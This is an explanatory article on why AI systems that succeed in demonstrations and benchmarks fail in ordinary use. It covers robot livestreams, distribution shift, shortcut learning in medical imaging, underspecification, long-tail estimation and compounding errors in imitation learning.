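# The deployment gap: why AI systems that work in demonstrations fail in ordinary use

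## What is the gap between a demonstration and a deployment?

The deployment gap is the difference between how well an AI system performs in a demonstration or test and how well it performs in ordinary use. It occurs in driverless cars, warehouse robots, medical software, voice ordering and software agents. Much of the gap arises because the system learned from one collection of examples and is then used on another. The system's model, a program that gets its behaviour from training data rather than hand-written rules, may be identical in both settings.

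A two-minute film of a humanoid robot clearing rubbish from a table in a shop shows that it can do that task. In November 2026 the Chinese manufacturer AGIBOT set a harder task by having six of its G2 robots staff an operating convenience store in Shanghai for 24 hours on a livestream. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that four of the six passed. The robot on shelf patrol could not keep up with the goods going out. The cleaning robot found a full bin during the night, left its route and ended up outside the shop. Full bins are among the most ordinary things a cleaning robot encounters, but someone making a short film has no reason to include one.

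### What each kind of evidence can show

In a demonstration, the maker controls the task, the place and the moment. A successful demonstration shows that a system can do the task, but gives very little evidence of how often it succeeds. A robot that succeeds half the time needs only two attempts, on average, to produce a clean film, and that film looks the same as one from a robot that fails once in a thousand tries.

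A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or inputs with a fixed scoring method, and its score is an average over that set. NVIDIA's RoboLab-120, for example, consists of 120 hand-selected tabletop pick-and-place tasks, such as putting a small red cup in a bin. The fixed set lets researchers compare two robots fairly, but a robot's score indicates how well it would work in a customer's warehouse only to the extent that the warehouse resembles those tasks. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that each trial on real hardware requires setting up the scene again, and that a benchmark loses some of its value once people care enough about it to cheat.

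A deployment begins when people rely on the system for work and stop choosing its inputs. Its record can show how often the system succeeds on whatever arrives, provided that someone counts the failures. AGIBOT's shop run falls somewhere between a demonstration and a deployment. The shop was open to real customers, but the company staged the event, it lasted a day, and participants added tests of their own, such as shaking a container while a robot tried to pick food out of it. NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* (2026) reports that the robots completed 1,730 tasks, of which 683, or about two-fifths, were greetings to customers. The others included 277 shelf inspections and restocking jobs, 147 coffees and 128 table cleanings. The article gives no count of attempts, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from these figures.

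### The same model under a different mix

An input distribution is the range of things a system meets, together with how often it meets each of them. Write P(x) for the share of inputs that are of kind x, and e(x) for the chance that the model gets an input of that kind wrong. The model's expected error is then an average, weighted by the mix:

expected error = Σ P(x) · e(x)

where the sum runs over every kind of input. Training settles how good the model is at each kind. The season, the city and the customers settle how much each kind counts.

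A hypothetical driving model correctly identifies what is ahead in 99% of images taken in dry daylight and 70% of those taken in rain. Rain appears in 2% of its test images. Out of 10,000 test images, the model gets 98 dry ones and 60 wet ones wrong, 158 in all, so its accuracy is 98.4%. In the rainy season, 30% of the images from the car show rain. Out of 10,000 of these, the same model gets 70 dry ones and 900 wet ones wrong. That is 970 errors, about six times as many as in the test, and its accuracy falls to 90.3%.

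The example also shows how a better test score can mislead. If engineers halve the error rate in dry daylight, errors on the test set fall from 158 to 109, but errors in the rainy season fall only from 970 to 935.

Statisticians call such a change in the mix "distribution shift" or "dataset shift". *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) defines it as a case where the training data and the environment of use follow different distributions, or P_train(y, x) ≠ P_test(y, x), where x is the input and y the right answer. An input from the same mix as the training data is in-distribution, and one from a different mix is out-of-distribution. Because the definition covers any change to inputs, answers or the relation between them, the literature divides it further. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes the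 usual division into three forms.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between input and answer, P(y|x), stays the same. The rainy season is an example, since a pedestrian in the rain is still a pedestrian. Covariate shift also happens indoors, in factories and warehouses. *Why AI Projects Fail, Part 3*, a letter by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, describes a factory's visual inspection system that was trained on one month of images taken on site and performed worse when the lighting changed.

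Prior probability shift, also known as label shift, is a change in how frequent each answer is. P(y) changes, while P(x|y), the way each class of thing looks, stays the same. Near a school at closing time, many more of the people standing at the kerb are about to step into the road, even if those who step out look just as they do elsewhere. In a warehouse, the share of damaged parcels may rise in the weeks before a holiday. Anyone who can find out the new frequencies can correct the model's output with Bayes' theorem, as *Shift Happens* (2021) describes. Suppose 1% of parcels were damaged in the training data, and the model gives a certain picture a 50% chance of showing damage. If 5% of parcels are now damaged, the correct figure for the same picture is about 84%. A machine that sets aside only parcels above 80% would let this one through unless the output was corrected.

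Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, so that the same input now calls for a different answer. A car that learned to drive where drivers may turn right at a red light has the wrong rule for a city that forbids it, even if it detects the light correctly. A warehouse sorting robot has the same problem when the warehouse starts sending all soft parcels to a different chute. *Shift Happens* describes concept shift as hard to adapt to in general, because the relation has changed in an unknown way.

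An operator who notices a shift may not know which form it takes. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), which deals with estimating how common each answer is in new data, notes that under its assumptions the data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from prior probability shift. If the cameras at a sorting centre record more dented boxes than before, damage may have become more common, or the centre may have taken on a supplier whose boxes dent easily but protect their contents just as well. The two explanations call for different corrections, so someone has to investigate which is true.

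### The long tail and the operational design domain

A test designer can think of rain, but much of what comes up in use belongs to the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a real share of the total. If there are a thousand such kinds and each turns up once in 100,000 inputs, then one input in every hundred comes from the tail. A test set of 10,000 inputs would contain no examples of about nine in ten of these kinds. For those kinds, e(x) is unknown, and a high average on the test set does not bound it.

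Makers respond in part by limiting the conditions in which a system operates. Its operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work, which for a vehicle covers roads, speeds, weather, hours and traffic. Limiting the domain removes some kinds of input from the sum in the formula. If the driving model above stays off the road in rain, its accuracy returns to 99%, but it refuses 30% of the work in the rainy season. An accuracy figure therefore means little without its domain, and two services with the same figure may differ greatly in usefulness.

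A warehouse owner can go further than a road operator and arrange the building around the robot. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that autonomous robots do well where the surroundings are controlled or forgiving and struggle elsewhere. Being able to arrange the surroundings explains much of this pattern. But a domain can exclude only the conditions that someone thought to name. The full bin in Shanghai, for example, was inside the shop, on the robot's route and within its working hours.

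### What a film can leave out

The most obvious omission from demonstration videos is failed takes. Rivière and Denain remark that most robotics demonstrations are short, heavily edited clips, which is why they treat an hour of uncut film as notable. Resets are harder to notice. Between attempts, a person may put a cup back on its mark or untangle a cloth, and viewers can't tell this from a film that begins with everything in place. In a workplace, the next attempt starts from wherever the last one ended.

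Videos of robots tidying bedrooms are also often sped up, to as much as ten times real speed. In a video of a robot putting earphones into their case, the playback speed varied, so Rivière and Denain could only estimate how slow the robot was.

A video of a robot may also not show whether a person is controlling it. In early 2024 a group at Stanford released a widely shared video of a robot called Mobile ALOHA. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, pointed out that the description under the video calls it a teleoperation system for collecting data, meaning that a person can steer it from outside the robot. Viewers who saw only the clip had no way to know this. Viewers can also overestimate what a robot can do. In Jeremy Hsu's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (Ars Technica, 2026), Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, says that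 people who see a humanoid robot dance assume it can do whatever a dancing person could do, and that many start-ups exploit this to raise money. Hsu also cites Dipam Patel, a doctoral researcher at Purdue University, who advises assuming remote control unless the company or the paper explicitly says otherwise. That seems a sensible default, since a company with an autonomous robot would want people to know it.

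The maker also chooses the objects, the background and the lighting. Rivière and Denain describe a robot that unlocked a door with a key, and oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole. They infer that it had trained on those particular locks. The film shows a real skill, but the robot may be able to use it on very few doors.

Their report judges each task on four points separately, and the same four points serve as a checklist for any demonstration.

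| Point to judge | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Reliability | How many attempts were there, and how many failed? Who reset the scene, and how often did a person step in? |
| Speed | Is the film in real time? How long does a person take over the same task? |
| Cost | How many machines, chargers and attendants does the work need, and under what restrictions? |
| Transfer | Did the robot meet objects or places that were absent from its training, without retraining? |

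Rivière and Denain say viewers should not assume transfer unless a demonstration explicitly shows it. They place each task in one of five classes: early research, significant limits in the laboratory, validated in the laboratory, pilot deployment, and production deployment. They think speed is the lesser obstacle, since a robot can make up for being slow by working 20 hours a day. But 20 hours is only two and a half eight-hour shifts, so a robot that takes more than two and a half times as long as a person still does less in a day than one worker. The usual range in their report is three to ten times as long.

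The checklist is most useful on a better-than-average demonstration, such as the one broadcast by the Californian company Figure. It showed humanoid robots turning parcels so that their labels faced down on a conveyor belt. According to Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test*, Figure planned to run the robots for eight hours and kept going when they finished without a reported failure. techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* concludes that the run proves humanoids can handle high-volume sorting.

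The film was long and shown live, which rules out hidden failed takes and altered speed. The robots handled 1,250 parcels an hour, or one in just under three seconds, which Figure claims is close to the pace of human workers. The company also says that no one was steering the robots. techAU saw them occasionally misjudge a grip or drop a bag, then try again until they succeeded. Figure adds that its software can trigger an automatic reset when a robot gets stuck. That would be valuable in a workplace, though a buyer would want to know how many resets there were. At this rate, a robot that needs help with 1% of parcels needs it 300 times in 24 hours, and one that needs help with 0.1% needs it 30 times. Four robots took turns at a single workstation while the others charged or waited, so the station costs more than the price of one robot.

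The evidence does not show that the robots' performance would transfer to a working warehouse, because the belt was a loop inside Figure's own building that kept bringing back the same parcels. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports investor Jesse Coors-Blankenship's view that this made it a test of reliability rather than a realistic measure of output for a busy warehouse. He is surely right. The parcels may have landed differently each time, but the robots would not meet a new supplier's parcel, a torn label or a leaking bottle unless Figure put it there. The eighty thousand parcels were a small sample handled many times, and supporting techAU's conclusion would require a belt that brings in parcels from outside. However long the robots run on this loop, the task remains validated in the laboratory by Rivière and Denain's definitions.

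By contrast, AGIBOT's shop run offered more variety and let the failures show, but TechSpot notes that the published account omits whether the robots needed charging breaks, maintenance or human help, and that their speed and cost compared with human workers are also unknown. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, advises buyers to ask a vendor for the log of exceptions, which records how often the machine stops, what it does then, and who notices. His example is Xiaomi, which ran two humanoid robots through an eight-hour factory shift with no reported malfunctions but declined to say how many parts they had sorted. Without that number, a buyer cannot calculate the cost of sorting one part or tell whether the robots did enough work to test their reliability.

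## Why does a model that scores well on its test set do worse on new inputs?

Engineers usually make a test set by setting aside a random part of the data they gathered for training, so it comes from the same sources, was selected in the same way and has the same quirks. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers distinguished several reasons why a score on such a set fails to hold elsewhere, mostly through experiments on programs that name the object in a picture. The models they tested and the scores are now out of date. The reasons still matter, though some have weakened far more than others in larger models.

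### Rebuilding a test set

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such as goldfish. For almost ten years researchers compared their classifiers on the same 50,000 images, which raised the suspicion that they had tuned their models to those particular pictures. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set using the original procedure (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

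The team took candidate photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used, and kept to pictures uploaded in a similar period. Paid online workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and ticked the ones that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. The team mixed original ImageNet pictures into the grids to measure their selection frequencies, then picked ten new pictures per class with a matching spread. Finally, they checked all 10,000 new pictures by hand to remove wrong labels.

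Every model did worse on the new set. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 pictures, chance could shift a score by about one point either way.

If overuse of the old pictures were to blame, the newest models, which came out of the most rounds of tuning, should have gained the least on the new ones. They gained slightly more. Across the models the two scores lay close to a straight line:

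new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each additional point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that overuse of the old set may still have inflated every model's score on it by the same amount, since that would not change the slope of the line relating old scores to new ones.

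They think it more likely that the new pictures were slightly harder. They made another set from the same Flickr candidates, using the ten pictures per class that workers had ticked most often. Average accuracy on this set was 2.1 points higher than on the original ImageNet test, compared with 11.8 points lower on the matched set. All the labels in both sets were correct, so the choice among correct pictures moved the score by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks published after AlexNet.

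*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) found a flaw in the matching. A selection frequency based on about ten workers is only an estimate. A doubtful picture that half of all workers would tick still gets seven or more ticks out of ten about 17% of the time. If the Flickr pool held many doubtful pictures, many of those with seven ticks got them by luck, and the new set was harder than its measured frequencies suggested. Some of the drop, perhaps much of it, would then come from the matching itself. This is little reassurance to anyone deploying a model, because the team worked hard to reproduce the original mix and still missed it, with a drop of 12 points, and an operator who installs a model in a new building makes no such effort.

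### Unusual views and damaged pictures

People who post photographs online tend to show a chair upright, from the front, in a room where chairs belong. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to avoid these habits. They paid nearly 6,000 workers to photograph household objects at home, with software choosing the room, camera angle and object's orientation at random. The set has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. On those 113, six classifiers trained on ImageNet and published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than they had on ImageNet. ResNet-152, from 2016, named 29% of the objects correctly, compared with about 95% for seven people in a preliminary test.

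Because the team had a record of how workers took each picture, they could see which conditions lowered accuracy. The accuracy gap between the best and worst conditions was 15 points for backgrounds, 20 for orientations and 15 for camera angles. When they kept only pictures taken under favourable conditions, accuracy mostly returned to its ImageNet level. The team ranked the conditions separately for each class after seeing the results, so chance alone would have produced some of these gaps, but hardly all of them.

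A little extra training on ObjectNet pictures helped but did not solve the problem. Eight pictures per class raised ResNet-152's accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 per class raised it to 50%. On eleven other datasets, eight pictures per class had added about 37 percentage points on average.

Clutter around the objects also lowered accuracy. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reran the test with each picture cropped to the object, and accuracy rose by 20 to 30 percentage points. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%. The models still scored well below their ImageNet results.

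*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark made by damaging ImageNet's test images. It uses 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. The content of each image and the correct answer stay the same, so any extra errors come from the damage. The paper reports a network's errors as a percentage of AlexNet's errors on the same damaged images.

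On clean pictures ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, made 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%). If it had kept its whole advantage, it would also have scored about 55 on the damaged pictures. It scored 76.7 on average, so its lead shrank from 45% fewer errors to 23% fewer. The loss depended heavily on the kind of damage. The network scored 57 with changed brightness, keeping nearly all of its lead, but 89 with a blur like frosted glass, losing most of it.

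Training a model on pictures with one kind of damage may not prepare it for other kinds. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which training on one type of blur did not help with other types. Similarly, a model trained on pictures with added fog may still fail when there is frost on the lens.

### Shortcuts: right answers for the wrong reason

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in actual use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied strongly on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they already thought cancerous. In use, the classifier would help make the diagnosis, so doctors would not yet have marked the lesions. The paper also credits Geirhos and colleagues (2020) with the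 point that many rules can do well on data drawn from the same mix as the training data, but only some of them match the solution the designers intended.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups published models that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these models had been trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. A model could then predict the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the sources.

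To test this, they trained models in the same way on two datasets. In the first, the positives came from a repository of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the negatives came from 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. In the second, both positives and negatives came from hospitals in one region of Spain, so the researchers expected fewer shortcuts. They then tested each model on unseen X-rays from both datasets.

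DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On X-rays from the same sources as their training data, the models had AUCs above 0.99. On the other dataset, AUC fell to 0.76 for one group of models and 0.70 for the other, so the first group lost about half of its advantage over guessing and the second about three-fifths. The Spanish data was not the safer choice the researchers had expected.

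The team tested two other possible explanations. One was that more complex models might be more prone to shortcuts, but simpler models showed the same gap. The other was concept shift, meaning that the definition of a positive case might have differed between sources. The published X-rays probably showed visible disease, while the Spanish hospitals had labelled patients by laboratory test. The gap remained when the team counted as positive only the Spanish X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

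Next they looked for what the models were using. Saliency maps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect the output, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side and the edges of the picture. The team then trained a separate network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and the reverse. It changed the lungs, so the data did contain real signs of disease, but it often changed the letters and borders too.

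The most direct evidence came from editing the X-rays by hand. The team swapped the side markers between one positive X-ray and one negative X-ray. For the negative patient, the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to one in two. For the positive patient, it fell only from above 99.9% to just under 99%, so the marker was a strong influence but not the only one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

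DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from recognising the disease. They didn't measure that share directly, but they give a good reason to think that even the scores at other hospitals overstated how well the models recognised it. Some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. A network can identify a patient's sex from X-rays at either group of hospitals, and if more men than women test positive in both groups, a model that uses sex will pass an outside test without detecting the disease. Passing a test at one new hospital is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model can recognise the disease.

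*Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the study (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021). In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that new network designs made little difference, while better data helped a lot. Later work supports him. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined four COVID-19 collections and found that models could use sharpness and contrast to predict the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public set assembled by computer scientists. It found neither shortcut in the three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three came from the Spanish project that had supplied DeGrave's positive X-rays. DeGrave's team had paired these with negative ones from a different collection, which suggests that the pairing caused much of the problem.

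### Equal scores, different rules

DeGrave also told Physics World that one set of published instructions can produce a range of models, because training involves chance. Training usually starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order. Engineers fix these choices with a number called a seed, and two runs with different seeds produce different models from the same data and code. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score about equally well on the test but follow different rules.

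Take a hypothetical parcel robot that estimates a parcel's weight from two cues: the reading of a scale, x₁, and the weight printed on the label, x₂. The scale is always right, and in the training data every label is right too. Then any rule of the form

prediction = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

makes no errors in training or on the test, whatever the value of w. In a warehouse where some labels are wrong, the error on a parcel is (1 − w)·(x₂ − x₁). A model with w = 1 ignores the label and stays correct, and a model with w = 0 repeats every mistake on the labels. The test cannot tell them apart, so the value of w depends on the seed and other details that nobody chose for this purpose.

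The surgical ink was a different problem from the parcels. The ink recorded a doctor's judgement, which might have been based on information missing from the picture, so a model had to use the ink to get the best possible test score. With the parcels, a rule that works in the warehouse scores just as well on the test as one that doesn't, so nothing in the training procedure favours the rule that works.

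D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model several times, changing only the random seed or a similarly arbitrary choice, and ran the copies on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe one behaviour. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, copies with nearly equal test scores behaved differently on the stress tests. Some had learned different shortcuts. This suggests that a mismatch between training data and use is not the whole explanation, because the copies should then have shown the same defects.

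A company that retrains its model every month can therefore get the same test score each time but a different pattern of failures in use. It needs to run its stress tests on the exact copy it will install, since results from last month's copy may not apply. But when several rules score equally well, steering a model towards the right one doesn't have to lower its accuracy on the ordinary test.

### New places and later years

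A move to a new site can bring all of these problems at once. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* describes a model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. The researchers also ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital, which gave an AUC of 0.861. A model that could recognise the hospital could therefore get most of its test score from that alone.

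Pooling data from the two hospitals probably still made the model better at the new site, because the data was more varied. The pooled model scored 0.815 in Indiana, while models trained on a single hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756, although the Indiana sample was small and the ranges of uncertainty overlap. But pooling also gave the model a shortcut that raised the test score by more than the real improvement.

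WILDS is a benchmark built from shifts of this kind. In its wildlife dataset, iWildCam-WILDS, a model identifies the animal in a picture from an automatic camera, and the shifted test uses cameras that were absent from training. A camera fixed to a tree photographs the same clearing thousands of times, so if deer often visit, a model can learn to label pictures of that clearing "deer". A new camera has an unfamiliar background (covariate shift) and may photograph a different mix of animals (label shift). The satellite dataset, FMoW-WILDS, adds a shift in time by testing on images from later years. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that models trained on one WILDS domain were consistently and substantially less accurate outside it.

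### Does a better test score still help?

A team that raises its model's score on the ordinary test set can generally expect the model to do better on shifted inputs too, meaning inputs that differ from the training data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared ordinary and shifted accuracy for a wide range of models and found a strong correlation on variants of ImageNet, on satellite images and on the WILDS wildlife pictures. The correlation held across network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

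Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a pattern could arise, though they do not claim that it is the true cause. Suppose that each picture has a difficulty and each classifier a skill, s. The difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the chance of a right answer rises smoothly with skill minus difficulty. A classifier's accuracy on the whole set is then

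accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, so that Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. A harder test set has a larger μ. If σ stays the same, every classifier slides down by the same number of standard deviations and the ranking does not change.

A drop in accuracy from 83% to 72%, roughly that of the best model on the rebuilt ImageNet, is 0.37 standard deviations. A drop of the same number of standard deviations takes a classifier with 98% accuracy to about 95.4%. It loses less than three points instead of 11, though it handles the shift no better than the weaker classifier. Its errors more than double, from 2 in 100 to 4.6, while the weaker classifier's errors rise by about two-thirds. The error rate is therefore more useful than the drop in accuracy when planning for failures, especially in a closed loop, where one error can lead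 to the next.

The correlation also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found it weaker on the WILDS tissue slides and for some kinds of artificial image damage. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with features irrelevant to the answer can reverse it, so that the models with the best test scores do worst after the shift. They add that shortcuts can have the same effect, so the correlation is least dependable when a model relies on them, which is when a team most needs it.

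### What larger models have and have not fixed

Since then, developers have moved from ImageNet's roughly one million training pictures to vast collections from the web. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures and released in January 2021, lost far less accuracy on several of these tests, including ObjectNet, than ImageNet-trained networks with similar scores on the ordinary test. Part of the improvement may come from the web collections containing more odd angles and poor photographs, which makes the training data more like the test inputs. Operators still benefit, as long as their inputs resemble something on the web.

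Language models show a similar pattern. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, their extensive training data gives them some resilience to mild shifts, but performance can drop abruptly when the input moves to another language or to highly specialised jargon. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes a way to measure this using real users' requests, divided into 192 pairs of datasets. For each pair, it adapts one model to the first dataset and another to the second, then compares both on the second. This separates requests that are hard for any model from those that are merely unfamiliar, which the rebuilt ImageNet could not do.

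Models that handle both pictures and text still have the older problems. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that models with strong scores on everyday photographs may still do much worse on medical images, charts, screenshots or unusual lighting. It also describes tests in which models often give the same answer after someone changes an object's colour or a number in a chart. *RemoteShield* (2026), which concerns models for satellite images, cites studies in which image damage substantially affected the reasoning of such models, and others in which rewording a question without altering its meaning changed the answer. These warnings are good evidence against assuming that none of ObjectNet's 40-point drop would remain with a current model, but they do not establish how much would.

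Larger training sets have probably helped most with unusual views and damaged pictures, because they contain more of them. They help much less with a shortcut that comes from how people gathered the data. For example, after adding another million negative X-rays from the same American hospital, its side markers would still be just as good a clue that an X-ray is negative. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding data does not necessarily help against shortcuts, and recommends less biased and more accurately labelled data instead.

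Only examples on which the competing rules disagree can resolve underspecification. For the parcel robot, a single wrongly labelled parcel with its true weight would determine the value of w, which a million correctly labelled parcels could not do. No amount of old data can show that a warehouse changed its sorting rules this morning.

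## Why do rare situations decide whether a system is reliable?

A team can measure how its system handles the situations in its records. It can't do this for situations it has never recorded, but it can estimate how often they will occur.

### How much is still unseen

The usual method goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who developed it while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). The Good-Turing estimate is

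chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of cases)

Suppose a driverless-car team has logged 10,000 scenes and sorted them into kinds, and 200 of those kinds appear only once. An estimated 200/10,000, or about 2%, of new scenes will be of a kind that is not in the log.

This works because each of the 200 one-off scenes has no other of its kind among the remaining 9,999, so it would have been new to the team if it had come last. If the scenes are independent draws from an unchanging mix, any scene was equally likely to come last. The chance that the last scene was new is then about 2%, and the chance for the next one is almost the same. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of all scenes, the expected unseen share after n scenes is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and the expected share of one-off scenes is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Each term in the first sum has an extra factor of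 (1 − pᵢ), which is close to 1 for rare kinds.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case average squared error at about 0.6/n for n scenes, so with 10,000 scenes the typical error is at most 0.8 percentage points. This is accurate enough to show that 2% of scenes are new, but not to distinguish a share of one in 10,000 from one in 100,000. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the unseen share is dependable without assumptions about the mix of scenes.

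The estimate also depends on how the team counts and categorizes what it logs. If the team counts scenes, hail that appears in 40 scenes from a single storm does not count as a one-off. Counting storms instead would avoid this error. Finer categories produce more one-off kinds, so two teams that categorize the same drives differently can get different estimates.

More data reduces the unseen share slowly when the tail is long. Imagine a tail with three layers, each making up 1% of all scenes:

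- 100 kinds that each turn up once in 10,000 scenes
- 1,000 kinds that each turn up once in 100,000
- 10,000 kinds that each turn up once in a million

After 10,000 scenes, kinds the team has not yet seen make up about 2.3% of the mix. The figure is 1.3% after 100,000 scenes and 0.4% after a million. Each tenfold increase in driving removes only about one percentage point because it mostly uncovers one layer and leaves the rarer ones hidden. With the first layer alone, going from 10,000 scenes to 100,000 would have cut the unseen share from 0.37% to almost nothing. A team with a short log cannot easily tell which kind of tail it faces. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) explains that the standard formula for predicting how many new kinds further data will reveal works well until there is as much new data as old, but can become unstable after that.

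A car may handle a new kind of scene correctly the first time, so ISO 21448, an international standard for driving systems, classifies scenarios by both whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that the standard requires a maker to prove through statistical testing that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if there is a heavy tail of rare scenarios, finding enough of the unknown hazards before release may cost too much, even if the car handles every known hazard well.

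### Many items and many steps

A robot that succeeds on 99.9% of items still fails 6,000 times a day if it handles six million items daily. If a worker needs two minutes to clear each failure, clearing them all takes 200 hours of work a day, or 25 eight-hour shifts. A short trial would probably not reveal the problem. In a trial of 100 items, this robot has a 90% chance of finishing without a failure, and a robot that fails ten times as often still has a 37% chance.

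Unfamiliar items can account for most of the failures. Suppose 2% of the six million are of kinds the robot has never handled. Even if it never fails on the other 98%, it must succeed on at least 95% of the unfamiliar ones to reach 99.9% overall. If it succeeds on only 80%, it fails 24,000 times a day.

Rare failures also matter more in long tasks. If every step must succeed and failures are independent, the chance of completing a task of k steps is sᵏ, where s is the success rate per step. A 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time if s is 99%, and about 95% of the time if s is 99.9%. To complete 99% of 50-step tasks, the system can fail on only about one step in 5,000.

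Correcting mistakes can help as much as making fewer of them. A robot that gets 1% of steps wrong but detects and corrects nine out of ten of its errors leaves only 0.1% of steps wrong, and completes about 95% of 50-step tasks. Multiplying the success rates of each step underestimates how many tasks will be completed when errors cluster. If the 1% of failed steps all fall within 2% of the tasks, the other 98% finish normally. The remaining failures may be harder to recover from, because trying again under the same conditions probably won't help.

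### When one mistake leads to another

In a closed loop, a mistake changes the inputs that follow. For example, a car can learn to steer by copying a human driver, which is called imitation learning. The human stays near the middle of the lane, so the training data contains few pictures taken from the edge of the road. If the car drifts to the edge, its inputs are out-of-distribution, and it becomes more likely to steer wrongly again.

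Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed how fast such errors can accumulate. Let ε be the chance that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert meets, and let T be the number of steps. If mistakes did not affect later inputs, the learner would make εT of them on average. In a closed loop, where mistakes do affect later inputs, the average can be as high as εT².

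*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for the square. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the learner is completely lost from then on, it gets all T − t + 1 remaining steps wrong. For small ε, the expected number of wrong steps is then roughly

ε · [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε · T(T + 1)/2

With ε at 0.1%, a 50-step task has about 1.25 wrong steps on average, compared with 0.05 without the loop. A 100-step task has about 4.9, compared with 0.1, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of wrong steps. About 95% of the 50-step runs contain no mistake, but in the rest the learner gets about half the steps wrong.

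This is a worst case, and on many tasks error grows more slowly. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that on some tasks total error does grow with the square of the task's length. A test on recorded drives cannot reveal this growth, because the recording follows the human's path whatever the model outputs, so the test measures only ε.

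Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), trains the learner on the situations its own mistakes produce. The expert first performs the task, and the learner trains on the record. The learner then takes control while the team records the situations it reaches. The expert supplies the right action for each one, the team adds these examples to the old ones, and the learner trains again on all of them. After several rounds, the data includes views from the edge of the road and the steering that brings the car back.

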